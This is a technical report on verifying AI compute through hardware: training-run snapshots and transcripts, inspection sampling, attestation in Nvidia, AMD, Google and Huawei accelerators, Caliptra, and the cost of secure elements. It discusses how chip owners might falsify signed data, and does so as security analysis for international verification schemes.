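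Inspectors learn almost nothing from the hash alone. The owner must also keep a transcript of the training run, including its settings, the data in the order it was used, and regular checkpoints of the weights. Computers that both sides trust then rerun a few segments, starting each from one checkpoint and checking whether the resulting weights are close to the next. The match won't be exact, because small hardware effects make even honest reruns differ.

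An owner might try to invent a transcript that leads to the same weights. The simplest lie is to claim that the snapshot shows a model's random starting values, before any training. Inspectors can rule this out by requiring every run to start from a known random-number generator and a short seed. Shavit also suggests that the chip log a hash of the settings and data before training begins. The owner can't yet know what weights a later snapshot will capture, so it can't tailor a false transcript to fit them. It isn't clear how to log the data in advance for reinforcement learning, in which a model may generate its own data during training. Researchers had already fooled earlier transcript checks when Shavit wrote, and he left a provably secure version as an open problem.

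### How many chips must inspectors examine?

Inspectors need to examine only a sample of chips, because one snapshot can expose a whole training run. Suppose an owner has *C* = 100,000 H100s, no training run may exceed *L* = 9.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and the owner secretly trains a model using twice that many. Only snapshots from the second half of the run are incriminating, since a run that stopped at the limit would have produced the same snapshots in the first half.

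At full speed, an H100 does *a* = 8.64 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a day, so the second half takes about 115,000 chip-days. Doing that work in *T* = 365 days takes 314 chips.

Each chip logs a snapshot every ten days on average (a rate of *r* = 0.1 per day), and inspectors draw a new sample every *T*<sub>m</sub> = 30 days. The chance that a chip logs at least one snapshot in 30 days is 1 − e<sup>−3</sup>, or 95%. The chance that a randomly chosen chip is incriminating is therefore

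*q* = (*L* / *aTC*) × (1 − e<sup>−*rT*<sub>m</sub></sup>) = 0.00314 × 0.95 ≈ 0.3%

If inspectors examine *N* chips over the year, they miss every incriminating one with probability (1 − *q*)<sup>*N*</sup>. To have a 90% chance of catching the owner, they need

*N* = log(0.1) / log(1 − *q*) ≈ 771

This is about 64 chips every 30 days, and less than 1% of the owner's stock over the year. The number depends heavily on the size of the forbidden run. A limit of 3.14 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, about the size of GPT-3's training run, would require 24,300 inspections, because the second half of the run would need only ten chips. A limit of 1.27 × 10<sup>26</sup> would require about 60.

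Shavit also estimated that enforcing the 9.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> limit worldwide would take about 232,000 inspections a year, assuming ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. If each inspector handled 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The number of inspections rises almost in proportion to the number of chips. Ten million chips was more than five times the world's stock in 2022, but stocks have grown quickly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly four million data-center GPUs in 2023 alone.

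The calculation assumes that each of the 314 chips either has an honest log or shows signs of tampering. If the owner can stop the logging without leaving a trace, *q* is zero and no number of inspections is enough. The firmware also has to recognize AI training and find the weights, which different programs store in different parts of memory. Accelerators run climate models and other scientific programs too, and Shavit had no reliable way to tell these apart from training. He concluded that some chips would have to be exempt until someone found a way to do so.

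### From snapshots to full accounts

O'Gara and colleagues later discuss Shavit's snapshots alongside signed meter readings, which reveal less about the model and don't require the firmware to find the weights. They suggest that a simple signing module and a secure meter might be enough to count operations without a full trusted execution environment. But a verifier can learn little from one chip's reading about a training run that uses thousands, and an owner could report only some of the chips. The verifier therefore also needs to know which accelerators were connected.

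*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes a signed certificate for every job, not just random snapshots. The owner would declare whether the job was training or inference (running a finished model), and where in memory the weights and data were. The chip's system software would then check the declaration against the program and the movement of data. For example, training involves the weights in operations that combine results from many chips. If the memory declared to hold the weights isn't involved in those operations, the real weights are probably elsewhere.

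Each chip would count the certificates it issued, to stop the owner from hiding any. The verifier would send a nonce and get back the signed count. If the count was 50 and the owner had handed over 49 certificates, one would be missing. The verifier could also add up the chip-hours on all the certificates and compare the total with the hours the owner's chips had been running.

The same paper expresses doubt that accelerators are secure enough for this. It notes that researchers on small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies' chips, and that manufacturers often can't repair a hardware flaw after the chip leaves the factory. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The paper therefore also recommends separate devices that record samples of the data passing between servers or measure the chips' power use. Owners could add some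 of these devices to existing accelerators, and a flaw in such a device wouldn't require replacing the accelerator.

None of these methods is ready for use between rival states. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* puts both on-chip metering and proof of training in its "requires R&D" category, meaning they are plausible but lack working prototypes. Scher and Thiergart were somewhat more optimistic, estimating one to five years for weight logging and one to three for checking transcripts.

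### How a sound signature can cover false data

A thief who steals a chip's key can sign anything, but an owner can also get false data signed without touching the key. The owner only has to interfere with the data before they reach the secure element, and there are several places to do it:

- **Between the arithmetic units and the counter.** If the counter covers only the circuits that normally do AI arithmetic, the owner can move some of the work to other circuits on the chip, at some cost in speed.
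- **Between the counter and the firmware.** Someone who can reset the counter or change its reading on the way can make a busy chip look idle.
- **Between memory and the hashing program.** The owner can direct the program to a region that contains a harmless model while the chip trains another one elsewhere in memory.
- **Between the hashing program and the secure element.** An attacker who controls the firmware can skip the hashing and send a value prepared in advance.

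Putting the secure element on the accelerator's die helps most with the last of these. If the secure element is a separate chip, messages between the two chips travel along wires on the circuit board, where an attacker can intercept and replace them unless the chips authenticate each other. If both are on one die, the attacker would have to either open the package and alter microscopic wiring or take over the firmware. Sharing a die doesn't make the firmware harder to take over, and a secure element that accepts whatever the firmware sends will still sign a false value.

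The weights also have to come from outside the die. An accelerator's main memory sits on separate chips in the same package, which connect to the processor through a layer called an interposer. O'Gara and colleagues warn that attackers may target these connections even if they can't alter the processor. They suggest pairing the parts, so that each checks the others' identifiers and won't work in an unfamiliar combination.

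*Verifying International Agreements on AI* raises the possibility of a decoy, a root of trust that isn't functionally tied to the chip around it. Such a secure element could be flawless, sit on the right die and answer every challenge correctly, whatever the rest of the accelerator was doing. An inspector would have to trace the wiring to the counters and memory as well as examine the element.

A more direct solution would be a circuit that hashes weights and results as they move through the accelerator, without relying on firmware to choose what to hash. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), no published design does this.

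False data can also be accidental. Alpay and Başaran (2026), in *Self-Verifying Measurement Records*, cite studies of large computer fleets in which about one processor core in a thousand gave wrong arithmetic results without reporting an error. A chip that nobody has tampered with could still sign such a result. Much of AI computation consists of multiplying matrices, and a verifier can check a product with far less computation than repeating the multiplication. Suppose a chip reports that the product of matrices *A* and *B* is *P*. The verifier picks a random list of zeros and ones, *x*, and tests whether *A*(*Bx*) equals *Px*, allowing for rounding. A wrong product passes one test at most half the time, so it passes *k* independent tests with probability at most 2<sup>−*k*</sup>. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, 20 tests take about 6 billion multiplications, compared with a trillion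 to repeat the calculation by the standard method. The chance that a wrong product passes all 20 is at most about one in a million.

If the owner might be dishonest, the verifier can look for evidence that doesn't pass through the chip's own circuits. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a program that examines the electric current flowing into a GPU. The program distinguished training from inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for families of models that were new to it. An owner could try to hide training by running it alongside declared inference, on the capacity the inference leaves free. The owner could also corrupt the comparison data by secretly training a model while the verifier records examples of permitted work.

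### "Signed by" and "computed by"

Suppose every link works and nobody tampers with anything. The owner trains a model on unregistered accelerators, copies the finished weights to chip 4711 and asks for a signature. The hash, counter, nonce and firmware measurement are all correct. The verifier can conclude that chip 4711 held these weights, but not that it trained them, because weights are only numbers and a perfect copy contains nothing that identifies the machine that produced them.

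AMD's SEV-SNP is a commercial technology that protects virtual machines from the operator of the computer they run on. The processor signs a measurement of the software loaded at launch, together with data supplied by that software (*AMD SEV-SNP*, 2026). The signature shows which software supplied the data, but to know whether the data are true, the verifier has to examine that software and trust that it ran as written.

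Rerunning a job has the opposite weakness, because a matching answer shows that the result is right but not which machine produced it. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes this gap in a system that checks GPU work by recomputing parts of it.

A certificate that shows a particular chip computed something has to connect the input, the program, the weights and the output, and the verifier has to trust the hardware and firmware that connected them. *Beyond Training* (2026) found no company that sells such certificates for the outputs of AI models. The closest products it found were from Anthropic and Google, which sign some of their models' intermediate reasoning but don't certify the whole process that led to the answer.

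Large training runs add a further complication because no single chip computes the result. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that a security processor attached to each accelerator send a verifiable receipt with every intermediate result, stating how much computation went into it. The next processor adds its own work and passes the receipt on. Adding up the totals would count some work twice. If chip A spends 5 units on a result that chips B and C both use, and each of them spends 3 more, their receipts both show 8. A chip that combined the two results would report 16 units, although the true total is 11. The receipts therefore have to list each source separately. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) estimates that a list of a million sources would take about 30 megabytes.

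The receipts cover only accelerators that issue them. An owner could do part of the training on other machines and bring in the result as ordinary data, which *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* calls "laundering." It suggests recording the hash and size of everything that enters the cluster. This would give inspectors a list of files to ask about, but they couldn't tell from a file's size how much work went into it. An 8.6-gigabyte file could contain unprocessed text or a model that took months to train.

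## How do today's AI accelerators prove their identity?

Nvidia's data-center GPUs have contained a chip-unique signing key since the H100. Earlier models could check their own firmware, but Nvidia says the H100's generation, Hopper, was the first with an on-die root of trust (hardware that the other security checks rely on without verifying) and a startup process that the chip can attest to.

Nvidia built these features for confidential computing, which lets customers rent a GPU without letting its operator read their data. The customer's software runs in a confidential virtual machine, a trusted execution environment (TEE) on the server's CPU. Before sending any data to the GPU, the customer can check that the GPU is genuine and runs the right firmware.

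Much of the design is secret, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed what they could from an H100 in a server with AMD processors. They modified Nvidia's open-source driver to record its exchanges with the GPU, then compared the recordings with Nvidia's patents and public descriptions.

### How an H100 attests

In their account, the process has seven steps:

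1. During manufacturing, the factory burns a unique Device Identity Key into the GPU's fuses.
2. When the GPU starts, its internal processors load their firmware in sequence. The GPU checks Nvidia's signature on each piece before running it.
3. The GPU mixes its fused secret with measurements (hashes) of some of that firmware to derive a second key pair, the attestation key. It signs a certificate for this key with its identity key.
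4. The verifier, a program in the confidential virtual machine, collects the GPU's certificates and checks that they lead back to Nvidia.
5. The verifier asks an Nvidia server whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates.
6. The GPU sends an attestation report signed with the attestation key. The report contains 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting, and a block that identifies the driver and firmware versions.
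7. The verifier downloads Nvidia's list of correct hashes for those versions, checks the signature on the list and compares it with the report. If everything matches, the user can put the GPU to work.

The certificates in step 4 form a chain of five:

| Certificate | Where the verifier gets it | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attestation | The GPU | Vouches for the attestation key |
| Device Identity | The GPU | Identifies this particular GPU |
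| Provisioner | The driver | Vouches for the Device Identity Certificate |
| Model | The driver | Links the provisioner to the root |
| Root | The verifier's own copy | Serves as the starting point for trust |

The driver also supplies a root certificate, but the verifier replaces it with its own copy. Otherwise, someone who controlled the driver could supply a complete chain of false certificates.

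A register of chips should record the identity key, because the attestation key changes when Nvidia updates the firmware that key depends on. The register's operator can't tell from the phrase "fused at manufacture" whether the chip generated its own identity key or a factory machine injected it.

### What the researchers saw and what they inferred

Gu and colleagues extracted the certificates and attestation reports, so they describe those from direct observation. They couldn't observe the GPU reading its identity key or deriving the attestation key, because both happen inside the chip in closed firmware.

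Gu and colleagues infer from Nvidia's patents that only one internal processor, SEC2, can read the identity key, and that SEC2 also produces the attestation report. But in a 2023 talk at GTC, Nvidia's own conference, the speakers said that a different processor, the FSP, handles attestation. The Device Identity Certificate corresponds to the permanent startup code of a third processor, the GSP. Gu and colleagues suspect that Nvidia moved functions between processors as the design developed. They argue that it makes no difference to security whether SEC2 or the FSP handles attestation, since the customer has to trust both anyway. That is reasonable for a cloud customer, but an inspector from a rival state may want to trace the wiring from the key to the circuit that signs with it, and would need to know which processor is involved.

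The researchers also tested how much of the GPU the server's operator can see. A GPU has a 16-megabyte window through which the rest of the server reads its control registers. The researchers read the whole window in about 4.2 million reads of four bytes each. With confidential computing on, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 returned other values. Nvidia hasn't published what most of its registers do, and the researchers urge it to explain why the registers behind those 1,042 reads have to stay visible.

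Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* claims that the private key in the company's newer Blackwell GPUs is "never exposed to software, firmware, or the host system". Outsiders can check that a GPU's signature matches its certificate, but they would have to open the chip to confirm that the key is never exposed.

### Nvidia's part in every check

Nvidia signs the certificates, publishes the correct hashes and decides which certificates to revoke. It also offers to do the whole comparison for customers through the Nvidia Remote Attestation Service. Customers can use another company's verification service, but that service may itself rely on Nvidia's. Intel's Trust Authority, for example, checks the report from an Intel CPU itself but forwards the GPU's evidence to Nvidia's service and includes Nvidia's verdict in its own. A state that distrusts Nvidia therefore gains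 little by using Intel's service to verify a GPU.

If someone steals a chip's key, Nvidia can revoke the chip's certificate so that verifiers stop accepting it. Verifiers need a recent answer about whether a certificate has been revoked, because an operator could save a reply from before the revocation and replay it later. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* describes a defense for the certificates behind the lists of correct hashes, in which the verifier sends a nonce with its revocation query and checks that the same nonce comes back. A verifier in a data center with no outside connection can't do this and has to rely on older revocation data.

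A genuine GPU can also fail attestation. Some Hopper GPUs can repair themselves by programming fuses to permanently disable a faulty memory channel. Nvidia warns that this changes the chip's measurements, so with some driver versions they no longer match the list of correct hashes. The identity key stays the same, so inspectors should treat a failed measurement differently from a failed certificate, because only a failed certificate casts doubt on the chip's identity.

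A successful attestation verifies a GPU only at the time of the check. Nvidia describes attestation as typically a one-time event at startup, after which the GPU handles requests without repeating it. The identity key therefore doesn't sign each answer an AI model produces, and a customer who receives an answer three weeks after the check has to trust that the protected session has lasted since then.

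### When confidential computing gets in the way

Some inspection methods conflict with confidential computing. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that Nvidia turns off the GPU's performance counters in the full confidential mode because an attacker could use them to infer what the GPU is doing. A regulator who wanted signed counts of a GPU's operations would want those counters on. A developer mode keeps the encryption and turns the counters back on, but an attacker could then use them to make the same inferences.

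The GPU also closes its test port in confidential mode, so an inspector would have to take the GPU out of that mode before reading the factory-burned ECID through the port.

Nvidia's white paper excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from the threats it covers. Gu and colleagues similarly exclude attackers who open the package to probe its wiring, reasoning that this is difficult and likely to destroy the chip. These exclusions are sensible for a cloud customer, but they leave out an owner who takes a GPU to a laboratory to forge its identity.

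### What changed with Blackwell

Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* describes single-GPU attestation as identical to Hopper's, down to the format of the results, so software written for the H100 works without changes. However, Gu and colleagues found driver code suggesting that, from Blackwell on, SEC2 can start the GSP, which the FSP did on Hopper.

Hopper and Blackwell differ more when several GPUs work together. On Hopper, a customer can put eight GPUs into one confidential virtual machine, but the data passing between them over NVLink (Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs) isn't encrypted. Blackwell encrypts this data, and can also encrypt its traffic with the CPU in hardware if the CPU supports this. On Hopper, software has to encrypt the CPU traffic and leave it in an unprotected part of memory for the GPU to read.

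Protection also slows GPUs less than it used to, which matters if regulators want owners to leave it on. Nvidia tested a large language model on B300 GPUs and found that confidential computing reduced throughput by 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on the workload. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports a loss of about 1–3% when running models on well-configured B200s. Training on eight B200s was 10–13% slower, because GPUs exchange far more data during training and have to encrypt all of it. Protection therefore slows training most, and large training runs are what many regulators most want to verify. For a company with 100,000 GPUs, a 10% slowdown in training is like losing 10,000 of them.

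The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI models from the most capable states, calls for a hardware-provisioned identity, secure key storage and attestation in every accelerator. Blackwell has all three, but the draft still judges it insufficient because Blackwell's memory isolation and code verification depend on a TEE in the CPU and its threat model excludes physical attacks. The draft warns that such features take years to develop, so buyers need to ask for them while a chip is still being designed.

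### Deriving a key for each layer of firmware

The H100's attestation key follows the same principle as DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine), a standard from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body. Under DICE, a chip begins with one secret and derives a new one for each layer of firmware it loads:

*K*<sub>1</sub> = *F*(*K*<sub>0</sub>, *H*(*L*<sub>1</sub>))

*K*<sub>2</sub> = *F*(*K*<sub>1</sub>, *H*(*L*<sub>2</sub>))

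Here *K*<sub>0</sub> is the chip's original secret, *L*<sub>1</sub> and *L*<sub>2</sub> are the first and second layers of firmware, and *F* is a function that is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. Permanent startup code computes *K*<sub>1</sub> and then blocks access to *K*<sub>0</sub> until the next restart. *L*<sub>1</sub> runs only after this block is in place, and it computes *K*<sub>2</sub> and erases *K*<sub>1</sub> before handing over to *L*<sub>2</sub>. Each layer can turn its secret into a key pair, with a certificate from the layer before it.

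An attacker who finds a bug in *L*<sub>2</sub> and steals *K*<sub>2</sub> can't work backward to *K*<sub>1</sub>. When the manufacturer fixes the bug, the hash of *L*<sub>2</sub> changes and the chip derives a new *K*<sub>2</sub>, which the attacker can't compute. Once verifiers stop accepting the old version, the chip has recovered from the stolen key without any change to its fuses.

A bug in *L*<sub>1</sub> is more serious. An attacker who has *K*<sub>1</sub> can compute *K*<sub>2</sub> for any version of *L*<sub>2</sub>, including a fixed version that the chip isn't running, and so produce false reports about the later firmware. Updating *L*<sub>1</sub> solves this because it changes *K*<sub>1</sub>, but no update can help if *K*<sub>0</sub> leaks.

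DICE also helps detect outdated firmware. Checking signatures at startup doesn't necessarily stop an owner from loading an old version with a known bug, because the manufacturer signed that version too. Under DICE, the old version gets different keys, so the owner can't pass it off as the current one.

Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes how this works in the BlueField-3, a network card with its own processors. One of its certificates contains a hash of the hardware configuration and the first updatable firmware, and the next contains a hash of the firmware that runs afterward. A verifier can use the chain to identify both the card and what it loaded. The document also covers newer networking parts, including the ConnectX-9 network card and the NVLink6 switch, which connects GPUs. An attestation from a switch identifies the switch but doesn't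 by itself identify the accelerators plugged into it.

### Caliptra

Caliptra is an attempt to give chipmakers one open root-of-trust design to build into their own dies. If each chipmaker used its own design instead, a data-center operator would have to evaluate dozens of them, mostly without seeing the designs. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025) lists CPUs, GPUs and storage drives among the intended products. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded the project and decide major technical questions by a three-quarters vote.

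In its basic form, Caliptra starts at the same time as the chip's existing root of trust and derives a DICE identity. The existing root of trust then measures the rest of the firmware and sends the results to Caliptra, which includes them in its attestations. Caliptra therefore relies on another circuit for part of what it signs. A larger version, the Caliptra subsystem, also includes a processor for the chipmaker's own firmware and can control the chip's startup.

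Its fuses and the electrical noise source for its random numbers sit in a wrapper around the core design. A verifier who has studied the published core still needs to know how the chipmaker built those parts, since a weak noise source can make every key guessable.

Version 2.0 added signatures designed to withstand quantum computers. If someone builds a large enough quantum computer, they could use it to compute a conventional private key from the public key in the chip's certificate. The owner couldn't then replace the key, because the factory fused it into the silicon.

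Caliptra's developers are also working on identities that can change. According to the CHIPS Alliance (2026) program for an industry summit in October, people typically treat Caliptra's certificates as fixed after manufacturing. In one talk, Microsoft engineers were to present a way for a chip to generate a new certificate chain from its internal secrets. In another, Google and AMD engineers were to present a specification that lets data-center operators and their customers issue their own certificates. The chip generates a new key pair and sends a certificate request that is cryptographically tied to its existing identity and measured state. A regulator could issue certificates the same way, but it would still need the manufacturer's original certificate to know which chip had sent the request.

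It is hard to tell which accelerators contain Caliptra. After the project's launch in 2022, SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra* predicted that Google and Microsoft would require a Caliptra-based root of trust in all the processors, network chips and storage controllers they bought for their data centers, which would put it in a large share of the world's accelerators. In *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025), Microsoft reported "broad adoption" but named no products. Axiado names its own server-control chip, which combines Caliptra with a PUF, but that chip isn't an accelerator. None of these sources names an accelerator on sale in 2026 that contains Caliptra, although a chipmaker could include it without saying so.

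### AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei

According to *AMD Instinct 455X targets Nvidia's Rubin directly* (Peddie, 2026), AMD's newest accelerator, the MI455X, has a silicon root of trust, a TEE and support for SPDM, the standard protocol that Nvidia's GPUs use to set up protected sessions. These features can support a chip identity, but a verifier can't tell from them whether each GPU has its own key, who certifies that key or how to check whether AMD has revoked it. AMD's launch announcement (2026) mentions secure boot and encrypted links between GPUs but not identity keys.

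The MI455X also shows that "on-die" can be ambiguous. It combines eight computing dies with two more for memory and cache. A secure element on one of them proves only that this die is present. To show that the other nine are the ones AMD packaged with it, the dies would have to authenticate one another, or an inspector would have to check that nobody had opened the package. Nvidia's B200 raises the same difficulty because it has two computing dies.

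In Google's TPU v5p systems, a separate security chip called Titan is the root of trust for the whole server and gives the machine a strong identity, according to dotmagazine (2026). That identity belongs to the server, so it doesn't show which TPUs are inside. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, elsiejang1's survey of public documentation on several companies' accelerators, reports that the newer TPUv7 has an integrated root of trust and secure boot. The survey doesn't say whether that root of trust holds a key unique to each chip. A Google representative told elsiejang1 at a workshop in October 2025 that TPUs didn't yet support confidential computing.

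The survey describes no identity key in Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia accelerators either. Amazon offers attestation for the software that decrypts a model's weights, but historically this has run only on the CPU.

Unusually, both companies design these accelerators and also operate them in their own data centers. If Google certified the keys in its own TPUs, an outside verifier would be relying on the chips' owner to vouch for them. On-die keys would still protect Google's customers from thieves and dishonest employees. To convince a foreign government, Google would need a second certifier.

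The most detailed evidence for Huawei comes from a prototype, *Ascend-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024). Researchers at Huawei and ETH Zurich built this confidential-computing system by changing the firmware of the Ascend 910A. They describe an on-chip security module that acts as the root of trust, derives keys and supports attestation. Unlike Nvidia's system, Ascend-CC doesn't need a TEE in the CPU, so a verifier has one less company's hardware to trust. It slowed a Llama 3 model by only 0.028%. The researchers assumed that the module was trustworthy and didn't consider attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as timing. The prototype shows that the 910A's hardware can support attestation, but not that the accelerators Huawei sells come with certified identity keys.

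### Recognizing a GPU by its timing

People who rent GPUs often can't use the manufacturer's attestation, even when the chip supports it, because the cloud company doesn't give them access. In June 2026, *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* tested a way to recognize a GPU without any key.

The method relies on the chip's layout. A GPU contains many small processors, called streaming multiprocessors, which share a cache. Some have a longer path to a given part of the cache than others, so their requests take slightly longer. The test program makes each processor fetch data from 32 places in turn while the others wait, and records the delays in clock cycles. The resulting table serves as the GPU's fingerprint. Anyone who can run an ordinary program on the GPU can measure it.

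The fingerprint can identify a chip only if the chip gives nearly the same table every time. The program took 358 fingerprints of an RTX 5090 running at full load for six hours. The typical processor's delay varied by 0.09 cycles, compared with an average delay of about 350, and every table had a correlation above 0.9997 with the first.

Different chips also have to give different tables. The researchers compared the RTX 5090, which has 170 processors, with an RTX PRO 6000, which has 188. After adjusting the measurements to remove differences in overall speed, they found that each of the 358 processors was most similar to another processor on the same GPU.

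However, this perfect score comes from only two chips of different models, so the program may have recognized the RTX 5090's general design rather than anything specific to that one chip. The experiment therefore gives no error rate for telling one RTX 5090 from another, which a chip register would need. The paper acknowledges this and cites earlier research on fingerprinting GPUs of the same model.

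The acceptable error rate depends on the task. Suppose two chips of the same model had a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching. A customer checking that a cloud company hadn't swapped one GPU for another could accept that. An inspector who found an unlabeled GPU and searched for it in a register of a million chips of that model would get about 100 false matches.

The method is better at identifying the type of GPU. Reads from locations spread across main memory showed that an H200's processors fall into two groups of 66, with a delay of 31 cycles for reaching the other group's half. A B200 has two groups of 74, one on each die, with a delay of 30 cycles. An older V100 showed no such division. A cloud company that charged for a B200 but supplied a V100 would have trouble hiding the substitution from this test. These results come from one GPU of each type.

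Six hours is also short compared with a GPU's working life. The tests don't show whether the fingerprint survives years of aging, or a move to another server with different cooling.

The fingerprint's biggest weakness compared with a key is that it isn't secret. The cloud company can run the same program on its own GPU, save the table and later feed the saved numbers to a customer whose software it controls. Measuring different locations each time would make this harder, but the paper reports no test against a host that fakes its timings, and it presents manufacturer attestation as the stronger method where available.

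## What does a secure element cost on the same die and as a separate part?

Nvidia's recent data-center GPUs already have an on-die root of trust with its own key, so the relevant cost for them is that of a better one. Other chipmakers may have to build one from scratch. A secure element takes up so little of an accelerator's die that area hardly matters, but putting it there ties it to a design cycle that takes years and to manufacturing processes that lack rewritable memory. A separate part costs between about 50 cents and five dollars and can be added to a circuit board within months, but the owner may be able to replace it or move it to another board.

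### How much of the die does it take?

The smallest relevant design performs only some of a secure element's functions. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes scattering thousands of small blocks across an accelerator. Each block controls a simple but essential operation, such as routing data, and allows it only if the block has recently received a signed license. The block generates a nonce, checks the signature on the license that comes back, and counts down the amount of computing the license allows.

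Petrie bases the size on a published signature circuit of roughly 9,000 logic gates and assumes four transistors per gate:

- One block needs 9,000 × 4 = 36,000 transistors, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000.
- An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so one block is 0.00005% of the chip.
- Ten thousand blocks are 0.5% of the chip.

The H100's die measures 814 mm², so 10,000 blocks would cover about 4 mm² if their transistors were packed as tightly as the rest.

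These blocks can't prove which chip they are in because they have no private key to sign with. They check other people's signatures with a public key that the factory builds into the circuit. This limited role is partly why they are so small. A secure element also needs storage for its key, a processor to run its firmware, and working memory. A Caliptra presentation at the chip-design conference Hot Chips (2023) lists fuses, permanent memory for startup code, a processor, cryptographic circuits, a random-number source, SRAM and connections to the rest of the chip. Many secure elements add sensors that detect abnormal voltages and temperatures.

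In *Unleashing OpenTitan's Potential*, Ciani, Parisi and colleagues (2024) adapted OpenTitan, an open-source secure element, to fit inside a larger chip and laid it out for a 22-nanometer process. The block took up 1.7 mm² of a 7.28 mm² chip. The flash controller and the memory that stood in for flash made up about 35% of the block, and the largest cryptographic circuit made up 11%. The researchers consider the block too big for small chips and suggest ways to trim it. It would take up only 0.2% of a die the size of an H100's, and most of it would shrink on a newer process.

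Caliptra gives a second estimate. Microsoft's Bryankel puts the complete version 2.1 subsystem at 1,640,145 gates. At four transistors per gate, that is 6.6 million transistors, or 0.008% of the transistors in an H100. The breakdown mentions processors and cryptography but no memory. If we add 256 kilobytes of SRAM at six transistors per bit, we get another 12.6 million transistors. The total is then about 0.02% of the H100's transistors, or 0.2 mm² at that chip's average density. In 2022, an engineer on the project told SemiAnalysis that an earlier, simpler version of Caliptra took up "well under 1mm2" on a 7-nanometer-class process, which is consistent with this estimate.

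Published gate counts for Caliptra conflict. Bryankel attributes about 62% of its gates, or roughly a million, to cryptography, the key store and the logic that moves keys. *Partial Number Theoretic Transform Masking in Post-Quantum Cryptography (PQC) Hardware* (2026) counts about 1.17 million for Adams Bridge alone, the part of Caliptra that handles quantum-resistant signatures and key exchange. Adams Bridge is only one part of what Bryankel counts, so the two sources must have used different counting methods or different versions. Even at three times Bryankel's count, Caliptra would be a tiny fraction of an accelerator.

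Separate chips are a poor guide to on-die area. Best puts a state-of-the-art authentication chip at about 2.5 mm², or 0.3% of the H100's die. But companies generally make such chips on older processes, where the same logic takes up more room. A separate chip also needs its own contact pads and power circuits, which an on-die block can partly share with its host. However, fuses and analog circuits such as voltage sensors shrink much less than logic does on newer processes. The comparison therefore supports an estimate of well under 1% of the die's area, but nothing more precise.

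### What that silicon is worth

Best estimates that a standard 300 mm wafer has about 70,000 mm² of usable area. If a leading-edge wafer costs $20,000 (an assumption, since foundries don't publish their prices), each square millimeter costs about 29 cents. Caliptra's estimated 0.2 mm² would then cost 6 cents, and OpenTitan would cost 49 cents if it took up as much area as it does at 22 nanometers.

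Manufacturing defects could cost more than the silicon. A GPU has many identical processors, and the manufacturer can switch off a few faulty ones and still sell the chip. It can't do that with its only secure element. If defects occur at random, with *D* = 0.1 per square centimeter, an element with an area of *A* = 0.017 cm² (1.7 mm²) contains at least one with probability

1 − e<sup>−*DA*</sup> ≈ 0.17%

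If every such defect ruined an accelerator that would have sold for $30,000, and the company couldn't get more wafers to make up for it, the average loss would be $51 per accelerator, about a hundred times the cost of the silicon. Shrinking the element to 0.2 mm² would cut the loss to $6. Adding a second copy of the element would nearly eliminate the loss, because a chip would be ruined only if both copies were faulty.

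### List prices for separate parts

Prices for external secure elements are public. The cheapest part compared here is a Microchip device that stores up to 16 keys or certificates and signs with elliptic-curve cryptography. In September 2026, Microchip's *ATECC608C* listed it at $0.73 to $1.23 for a single chip, depending on the version, and $0.49 to $0.81 each for 5,000 or more.

TPMs, the standard security chips in laptops and servers, cost more. DigiKey, an electronics distributor, lists one from Infineon at $4.23, or $2.39 each for 1,000. STMicroelectronics sells its own for $3.93, or $2.27 each for 500. NXP's SE050, a secure element for connected devices, costs €3.99, or €2.13 each for a reel of 3,000, according to DigiKey's *IoT Secure Element 20-HX2QFN (3x3)*.

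Tamper resistance evidently doesn't make a small chip expensive. Best puts ordinary microcontrollers, which have much weaker protection, at about $1. But the cheapest parts have limits. Microchip's part signs only with a 256-bit elliptic curve, so a verifier who wanted quantum-resistant signatures would need a different part.

A $2.39 TPM would add less than 0.01% to the price of a $30,000 accelerator. The manufacturer would also have to find room on the board, attach and test the part, and get a certificate for its key. Even if those steps cost ten times as much as the TPM, they would add less than 0.1% to the accelerator's price. There is therefore little reason to prefer either a separate part or an on-die secure element based on price per unit.

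### Keys are easy to store, counts are not

An identity key doesn't have to change, so it can be stored in write-once memory, which is available on the newest processes. According to Electronics World's *eMemory's NeoFuse one-time programmable memory suitable for Advanced AI and HPC devices*, eMemory has a write-once memory of up to 4,096 × 40 bits for one of TSMC's 3-nanometer processes, enough for 640 keys of 256 bits. For TSMC's N4P process, a close relative of the one used for the H100, eMemory offers write-once memory with a built-in PUF. This memory needs no additional masks, the patterned plates that a foundry uses to print each layer of a chip.

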